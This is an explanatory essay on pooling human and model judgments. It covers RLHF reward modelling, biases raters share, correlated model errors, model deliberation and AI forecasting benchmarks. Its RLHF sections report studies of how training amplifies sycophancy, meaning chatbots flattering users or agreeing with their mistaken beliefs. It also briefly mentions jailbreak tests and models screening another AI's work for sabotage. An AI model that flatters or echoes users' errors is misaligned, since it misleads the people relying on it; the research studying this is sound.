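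Koopman and Zuccon could not determine the cause because companies rarely disclose their training data. One possible cause is selection. If people who know a myth is false write about it more than people who believe it, the training text may contain more debunking than belief. Later training may also have corrected some errors.

However, the models still retained both the myths and the arguments against them, and the prompt affected which appeared in their answers. When the researchers had a model write a passage in favour of each myth and then showed it that passage, the share of myths it accepted rose from 22% to 65% for Llama 3.3 and from 8% to 51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

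*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports the opposite result for autism. Three models averaged an error rate of 44.8% on statements about autism, compared with 36.2% for 178 people in Spain. This comparison is unreliable because the researchers scored people and models differently, and the people's results on the individual statements imply an error rate of about 24%, not 36.2%.

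Models also make errors that do not appear in the writing they were trained on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training on many people's writing would produce some false statements even if the text contained none. When asked for the title of one researcher's dissertation, three popular models all gave wrong answers. Few people had written about the dissertation, so the models had little text to learn the title from.

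### Proofs that nobody had written

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Neither voting nor selection among earlier writers could have produced this proof, because none of them had one. Generalization may have helped, since a proof can combine methods from different fields, but settling a question that had been open for more than 160 years is much harder than combining known facts in two steps. Zhang and colleagues say that their denoising results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Abreu and colleagues likewise do not include the discovery of new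 skills in their three routes.

Mathematics also offers a reliable way to check an answer, which most writing does not. Alpöge's proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). With such a check, a model can make many attempts and keep one that works, just as a group of puzzle solvers needs only one member to find the answer if the others can recognise it.

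Lin gives several examples of search guided by a check. FunSearch pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals, and it has found new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve, a similar system, matched the best known solution on most of the 67 mathematical problems it worked on and improved on it for several.

Engineers can also use checks during training by rewarding a model for answers that pass. This makes the model more likely to use methods that succeed, even if few writers used them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned entirely this way, playing against itself without any human games.

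Claude learned from human writing and could hardly have written a proof without the mathematics in it. But no one can tell from the proof alone how much came from that text and how much from later training, search or Alpöge's guidance. Lin notes that search guided by a check works less well when people disagree about what counts as a good answer. No program can verify advice about a career or a friendship the way Lean verifies a proof, so there a model depends more on what the people whose writing it learned from believed and on what the people who rate its answers prefer.

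## Models trained on pooled human ratings

Imitating text does not by itself make a chatbot polite or helpful, so developers train it further on people's opinions of its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Most crowds answer a question once and somebody uses the result, but in RLHF developers use the second model's predictions to train the chatbot repeatedly until it scores well on the raters' pooled judgment.

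### From comparisons to a reward model

The process has four steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to a question, and a rater picks the better one.
2. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developers combine their choices, often by majority vote.
3. The developers fit a reward model, a neural network that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score.
4. They train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

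The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(a beats b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾/(eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾),

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

In the fourth step, the developers maximise

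average score − (1/β) × distance from the starting model,

where the distance measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved and β sets how hard the training pushes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that perfect training would give each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr).

Raters who work alone cannot copy one another, but they see the same two answers, so they can make the same mistake. They need less skill than the task itself demands, since recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. The reward model pools comparisons across many questions, so one rater's random errors largely cancel out, but it cannot distinguish an error that most raters share from a real merit of the answer. In the fourth step, which has no equivalent in ordinary voting, the chatbot writes new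 answers. Some are unlike anything the raters saw, and the scores for those may be wrong.

### Facts and preferences

Whether a majority of raters can be right depends on what they are judging. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may apply the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide on the public's behalf.

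Condorcet's reasoning applies when ratings are evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug. Ratings can also be evidence about a community's standards. If 60% of raters find a joke offensive, that percentage is itself the result, and reducing it to a majority "yes" discards information.

When raters say which of two poems they prefer, there may be no correct answer. In that case, more raters give a better estimate of what the population likes, but no rater is more accurate than another, so there is no best individual for the crowd to beat. Coyne recommends choosing people with relevant expertise for questions of fact, and a random or representative sample when raters are meant to represent the public.

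Many comparisons mix the two, because one answer may be more accurate and the other kinder. Coyne therefore suggests asking raters about each quality separately, and choosing the raters and pooling method that suit it.

### When the majority's favourite loses

Pooling preferences into one score can produce a surprising winner. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

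Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Most raters rank answer A first, so A beats every other answer by a majority, but answer B gets the highest score. The fitted scores predict that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when only 45% would. This happens because the best fit has to match each answer's average win rate, and with one score per answer it cannot also match the result for every pair of answers.

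B wins only because C is included, even though nobody prefers C to B. Without C, A would beat B by 55% to 45%. If C is only a clumsy rewording of B, the result depends on how many versions of B the chatbot happened to write. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which produce many paraphrases. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

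Raters can also manipulate the result. If A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, the averages would be 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A would win.

If A is true and B is false, the training has overruled a correct majority. If the question is a matter of taste, B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. Critics of the Borda count say it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests, based on the theorem rather than on measurement, that this could help explain why chatbots can feel like "the safe average".

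Developers who take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores would get A in this example. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for every answer, but in a real network the scores depend on one another. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies simple reward models with this limitation. Given two answers, these models can give the lower score to the one every rater prefers.

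Majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes choosing answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other mix of answers would beat this one on average. The earlier example has no cycle, so this method would always pick A.

### Strong and weak preferences

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A few users badly need the information, but training on the pooled comparisons makes the chatbot leave it out.

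*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large such losses can be. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit a chatbot could give its users to the average benefit it does give. Suppose users choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time and are less decisive when the answers are closer in value. If each user makes one comparison, every method of pooling has a distortion of at least 2.5, so in the worst case users get at most about 40% of the possible benefit.

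When users' choices are very decisive, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit, and it can be far worse when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting model. Nash learning, an alternative that trains a chatbot to write answers raters prefer to any rival's, comes close to the limit.

However, the worst cases may be rare. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues), a reply that shares an author with the original paper, shows that a model trained with RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model if the rated answers resemble those the starting model writes. If they do not, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Differences in taste alone are therefore a weak reason to expect RLHF to fail, and errors that raters share are a stronger one.

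### Errors that raters share

Raters tend to slightly favour longer answers. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answer was on average 2.87 words longer. Part of this preference may be sensible, since a longer answer can contain more information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that the beginning of an answer influences raters' choices too much.

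Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a weaker and more uneven effect in three rating datasets. Chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on ratings therefore puts some pressure on chatbots to agree, but does not push them towards flattery in every case.

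A third tendency raters share, according to *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is that they systematically favour text that reads like what they already know.

Some ratings may not reflect any opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0 for harmfulness, though the requests differed only in wording.

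Pooling removes random contradictions, but these leaned in one direction. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The remaining raters were not necessarily right, because someone who calls nearly everything extremely harmful will also look consistent.

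Reward models add errors of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to include features such as jargon or vagueness, then compared people's choices with those of four reward models. The models favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did, but favoured agreeable answers about as much.

### How training amplifies a shared error

Raters can score an answer highly because it is good or because it appeals to an error they share. The chatbot gets the same reward either way, so training makes both kinds of answer more common. Suppose a chatbot is at first equally likely to give either of two answers, and raters slightly prefer one. The table shows how often it would give the preferred answer after perfect training.

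| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The arithmetic is the same as in extremizing a forecast, with β in place of a, but a bias that raters share provides no separate evidence to justify the extra confidence. If 60% of raters choose an answer only because it is flattering, the formula amplifies this mild bias. How often the trained model gives the flattering answer also depends on the starting model. If the starting model gave it only 1% of the time, training with β = 5 would raise this to 7%.

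*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the answers the starting model might give, those that show the behaviour have a higher average value of e^(βr) than those that don't. Here r is an answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. This average gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can be enough to make flattery more common.

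Researchers tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

Next, they had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the winning answer repeated the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others. Optimising against a score can thus make a chatbot more or less truthful, depending on whether truthful answers score higher. Since the experiment measured reward models rather than people, it does not show how much of the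 problem came from raters.

The same process can narrow a model's output. If two jokes are equally funny but 60% of raters choose the more familiar one, a model trained with β = 10 will tell that joke 98% of the time. *Verbalized Sampling* treats raters' taste for the familiar as a major cause. It recommends asking the model for several answers and a probability for each, a method that requires no further training.

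The narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have chosen evenly among several options, they gave the same option more than 94% of the time. The paper traces this to training models to follow instructions, which can involve more than ratings, so raters' tastes may be only part of the cause.

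### Finding better raters

When raters disagree about a fact, developers can estimate who is reliable. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979, for cases in which several doctors assess the same patients. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error, judged against those answers.
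3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The method needs several raters per question, and it assumes that their errors are independent of one another given the true answer. As with the weights in the IQ-test experiment, a rater who is right when everyone else is wrong will look unreliable. Developers also cannot easily screen out poor raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency, so developers would have to repeat some questions to find out who is consistent.

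Experts can catch factual errors that other raters miss, but a doctor's medical expertise gives them no special authority over how cheerful a chatbot should be. Even a well-informed rater can approve advice that later turns out badly. *RLHS* (2025) therefore simulates the consequences of an answer before asking for the rating, which can only help if the simulation is realistic.

### Separate scores and checks

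Another remedy is to stop combining conflicting judgments into one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons, half labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
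| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, judging answers by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Scoring answers by the low end of that range penalises those on which the two standards conflict. This more than halved the preference for harmful answers without making the model worse at judging helpfulness.

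Developers can also fit separate models for different groups of people. This preserves real differences in taste, but somebody has to choose a model for each conversation, and each model will still learn the errors its own group shares.

Developers don't need raters' opinions when a computer can check the answer. For other answers, they can subtract points from responses that show a known bias. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a chatbot agree with false beliefs more often, but applying it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement.

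*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can also make another worse. It cites a study in which two methods of reducing the preference for long answers more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer.

Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Google's model Gemma to compare answers under principles written for Claude that explicitly discourage flattery. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded flattery. The reward model scored named traits separately, so the researchers could correct this by requiring the weight on flattery to be zero or negative, but this correction would not work for a bias that nobody had named.

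### Raters who know less than the model

Raters increasingly judge work they could not do themselves. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI studied a proxy for this problem, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model and found that it often became more accurate than the weaker model. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal before this training, and scattered mistakes are harder to learn than a consistent pattern.

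Later work shows that whether a student model surpasses its teacher depends on the conditions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports an experiment with small networks in which the teacher was right 85% of the time. A student with 75 training examples memorised the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, and ended up about as accurate as the teacher. A student with 2,000 examples became more accurate than the teacher.

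*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests students on text that differs from their training examples. The table shows how far the students closed the accuracy gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers.

| Training labels | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| One weak teacher | 11% | 30% |
| Ensemble of three weak teachers | 7% | 29% |
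| Three weak teachers with learned weights (RAVEN) | 75% | 86% |

The plain ensemble was no better than a single teacher, as one would expect if the three teachers made mostly the same errors. Learning how much to rely on each teacher helped far more, but the whole gap was only about four percentage points.

A strong model can also get worse by learning from a weaker one. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), several ways of doing this lowered a Qwen model's average score on open-ended answers from 38 to below 30, while the paper's own method raised it to 55. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) estimates which questions the strong model can already answer, so that it can avoid learning the weaker model's mistakes on them. These estimates carried over to some extent to new subjects and harder questions, but researchers could check them against known answers, which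 raters do not have when the work is beyond their ability.

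## Crowds of language models

Besides using several models to train another, developers use crowds of language models to answer questions directly. They can ask one model the same question many times, ask several different models, or let models discuss the question before they answer. Repeated answers from one model share the misconceptions it has learned. Different models may have different misconceptions, although they learn from much of the same text. Models that discuss a question may correct one another, but they may also persuade one another to make the same mistake.

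### Many samples from one model

At a temperature above zero, a language model can reason differently each time it answers a question. Self-consistency takes advantage of this variation:

1. Ask the model to reason step by step towards an answer.
2. Repeat the same question many times, for example 40.
3. Ignore the reasoning and choose the most common final answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in a 2022 paper, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points over a single answer at a temperature near zero. The vote combines all the lines of reasoning that end in the same answer, however the model words them, which lowering the temperature does not do.

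The gain levels off because the samples all come from the same set of probabilities. As their number grows, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, and further samples don't change the result. Halving the gap in probability between the right answer and its nearest rival roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to reach this point.

Suppose a model faces three kinds of question, and whenever it gets a particular question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. Each sample is right 80% of the time on half the questions, 60% of the time on another fifth, and 2% of the time on the remaining 30%. The table compares a majority vote with a perfect checker, which finds the right answer whenever at least one sample contains it.

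| Samples per question | Majority vote | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 61% | 73% |
| 25 | 67% | 82% |
| 101 | 70% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 100% |

The vote can never exceed 70%, because a wrong answer always gets the most votes on the hardest questions. If a checker can recognize the right answer, each further sample is another chance to find it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt each, and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. However, the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to count successes, and a programmer with a new fault may not have tests that good.

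A flawed check can lose most of the gain from repeated sampling, as it can in a group solving puzzles. If the checker judges each solution's reasoning separately and accepts 10% of the wrong ones, only 17% of the solutions it accepts on the hardest questions are right. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful for computer-checked proofs and well-tested programs. Nobody can check a forecast before the event, so repeated sampling can reduce the noise in a forecast but not the model's bias.

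### How often models make the same mistakes

Asking different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and often they do not. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in a 2025 paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

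Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are wrong on 9% of the questions, and an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If both are wrong on 20% of the questions instead, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, an answer they agree on is right only 83% of the time.

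Models also resemble one another on questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, another 2025 paper, Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Because no answer was wrong, the experiment measures the spread of answers, not the correlation of errors. It does show that asking more models may add little variety for someone who wants different ideas.

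### Pooling forecasts from different models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions. Douven reports that they could not distinguish the median's accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. With 31 questions, however, they could have detected only a large difference, and the models are now several generations old.

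Douven's study used 15 models and questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models answered without searching the internet. Some models' training text may have included the outcomes, so the main test used 94 questions that closed after every model's training data ended. Douven compared three ways of combining the models' answers: plain averaging, a logistic regression that gives each model a fixed weight, and a small neural network. The last two were trained on 160 earlier questions.

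| Forecast on the 94 questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Weights learned by logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Median of the models | 0.343 |

Both learned methods beat all 15 individual models, including the best in hindsight, but so would a forecast of 50% on every question. That constant forecast would also have beaten the neural network, which scored 0.264. The logistic regression improved on it by only 0.009, which could be luck on 94 questions.

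Douven attributes the gain to models whose errors differ from the rest. The regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to such models (a correlation of 0.48), and its weights had almost no relationship to the models' individual accuracy. But with 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could also arise by chance. Another explanation is that the models were overconfident and the learned methods corrected this. Douven found that a formula using only two models did nearly as well as the regression, with a score of 0.243:

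forecast = 1/(1 + e^(−(g − h))),

where g is the probability from Gemini Pro and h the probability from Claude Haiku. This formula can never give a forecast below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids the large penalties that confident mistakes bring. Low error correlation may still have contributed, but the study does not separate the two effects.

The human market was far more accurate. On the original 208 questions, the models' mean scored 0.266 and the market scored 0.132, based on prices from no later than August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. Traders could react to news and to one another's bets, so the market was a harder standard than the volunteers in the 2024 study.

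Past performance was also a poor guide to the best model. Claude Opus ranked second on the 208 questions but ninth on the 94 clean ones, while a small Llama model rose from 14th to sixth. Someone choosing a model from the first ranking would have been selecting partly for memorized outcomes.

A tournament on business ventures had the opposite result for crowds. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so no model could have seen the results. Each model produced a full ranking from 870 comparisons, judging every pair of projects twice, once in each order.

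The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, and the best human forecaster about 60%. No ensemble of models, and no team of models and people, did better than Gemini alone. However, Gemini was identified as the best only after the results were known, and with only 30 projects, luck could have had a large effect. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to nearly 0.9. Several other models had correlations above 0.6, so the tournament cannot show that Gemini would win again.

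The two studies tested different things. Douven's successful methods used past questions to learn how to correct the models, and his simple average did badly. In the venture tournament, the best model may have been far ahead of the others, or the models may have shared too many errors for pooling to help.

### Letting the models talk

Small groups of people can improve their estimates by discussing them, and two of the researchers who found this have since tried the same procedure on models. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a simulated chatroom. Each model first answered alone, then exchanged messages of about seven words with the others for up to ten rounds, until they agreed on an answer.

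The models estimated the number of discs in photographs of a jar, rated scientific papers that a conference had accepted or rejected, looked for sabotage in records of another AI system's work, and forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. In all four tasks, the answers the models agreed on were more accurate than the average of the same three models' first answers. In the jar task, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5, which is still very poor. Seeing one another's numbers without discussing them helped less than discussion did.

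Some of the evidence for these gains looks stronger than it is. The paper's most extreme significance tests compare thousands of overlapping resamples of the same answers, so drawing more resamples would make the results more extreme. Case-by-case comparisons are a better guide, and they also favour discussion, which improved the crowd's forecast for 31 of the 44 World Cup results and its suspicion score for 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage.

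On the World Cup, the discussing models were about as accurate as Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money. The models had no news and no training data from after July 2025, while the market's prices reflected injuries and recent form. The discussing models did much better than Douven's, but 44 football results are a small and narrow test.

The best single model still beat the discussing group in three of the four tasks. Google's model beat it on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's beat it on the papers. In the sabotage task, Anthropic's model was slightly ahead of the group, but this could have been chance. Google's model was the least accurate of the three on that task. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that discussion is useful because nobody could have known in advance which model would be best.

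That is true for someone who must choose one model for all four tasks before seeing any results. It is less convincing for a single task. Someone with a few photographs of jars containing a known number of discs could have tested the models, much as Cooke's method tests experts, and would probably have found that Google's counted discs best.

The discussions may not have produced new ideas. A group that moves towards its most accurate member will beat the average of its initial answers, even if discussion only identifies which member to follow. Since the best model usually beat the group, this could explain much of the gain.

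In the two tasks where the researchers tested it, discussion among three copies of the same model was not measurably better than averaging their separate answers. The copies share the same knowledge and habits, so one is unlikely to correct another's errors. But copies of a better model can still outperform a mixed group, as three copies of Google's model did on the jars.

### Metaculus's tournaments for bots

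Metaculus also runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, called bots, compete on the same questions as ten professional forecasters. Unlike the models in Douven's study, most bots search for news before they forecast. Many bots are themselves small crowds, because their makers pool forecasts from several models or several forecasts from one model.

The tournaments cleanly test a select crowd of bots. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the professionals did not answer, combined the top ten's forecasts, and compared this combined forecast with the professionals' on 99 other questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the next season. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

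| Season | Top bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means giving it 0.3% less. The professionals' lead in each of the two 2026 seasons was small enough to be due to chance.

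Pooling all the bots clearly did worse than pooling the top ten. In spring, the top-ranked bot alone scored about −4.5. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear difference between sizes, and larger teams were steadily less accurate until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Pooling a few bots seems to have beaten the best identifiable bot, although the difference could be due to chance.

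The larger teams are probably limited because the additional bots are less accurate and may make similar errors to the others. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten best-placed bot makers who replied all said they used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine used the same version, GPT-5.4. One maker included xAI's Grok because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models, and finished 11th. A single bot's result is weak evidence of whether including Grok helped.

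Individual professionals kept more of their lead over the bots than the team did. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Pooling may help bots more because their individual forecasts are noisier, just as pooling narrowed the gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. The professionals could also read one another's forecasts and comments, so their individual scores may already have included some of the benefit of pooling.

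### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It keeps adding questions about future events, so that models cannot have learned the answers in training (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Each round has 500 questions. Half, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A computer generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The two halves count equally, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

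In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for information, collects forecasts from an ensemble of models, and has another model analyse their reasoning and give the final probability. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 from a test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, so the data are quite consistent with equal accuracy. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

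The human score comes from the median of 39 superforecasters' forecasts, so it is the score of a select crowd. A reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute objected that comparing one model with such a median is unfair to the model. The objection is reasonable, because a system that matches the superforecasters' median is probably better than most of them individually. But Cassi's system is an ensemble, so comparing it with the median is closer to comparing two crowds.

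Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, replied a week later. *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, working largely alone with little chance to update. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Discussion and frequent updating improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, so a team of superforecasters that did both would probably beat the 2024 score.

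Metaculus's tournaments do not have this weakness, because the professionals forecast the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cited them as evidence that people were still ahead "by a large margin". This was true of the results up to 2025, but the results of the two 2026 seasons, which Metaculus published after Good Judgment's reply, were close to a tie. Good Judgment also says that models have not matched its superforecasters in work for clients, but it calls the sample small and gives no figures.

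Its other main objection is that a model can score well by copying a human crowd. For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench can show forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much the forecasters added to those prices. The scores below are on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 50.

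| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Most of the test models' accuracy came from the price, and they would have been more accurate if they had copied it unchanged. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. In so many tests, a few entries would look good by luck, and after a correction for this, none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both were significantly more accurate than the price without the correction. Dominus argues that omitting it is fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

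The superforecasters also saw the prices, so access to prices does not explain why Cassi's system matched their performance. But the comparison on these questions shows how well people and machines improve on an existing human crowd, not how well the machines would forecast without one.

The data questions have no such prices, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on them by May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only the data questions. Computers are good at looking up long data series and calculating past frequencies, so the Forecasting Research Institute considers the market questions a better test of judgment in some ways.

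The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, still citing the July announcement as evidence. He estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. He is less sure how well AI handles other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.
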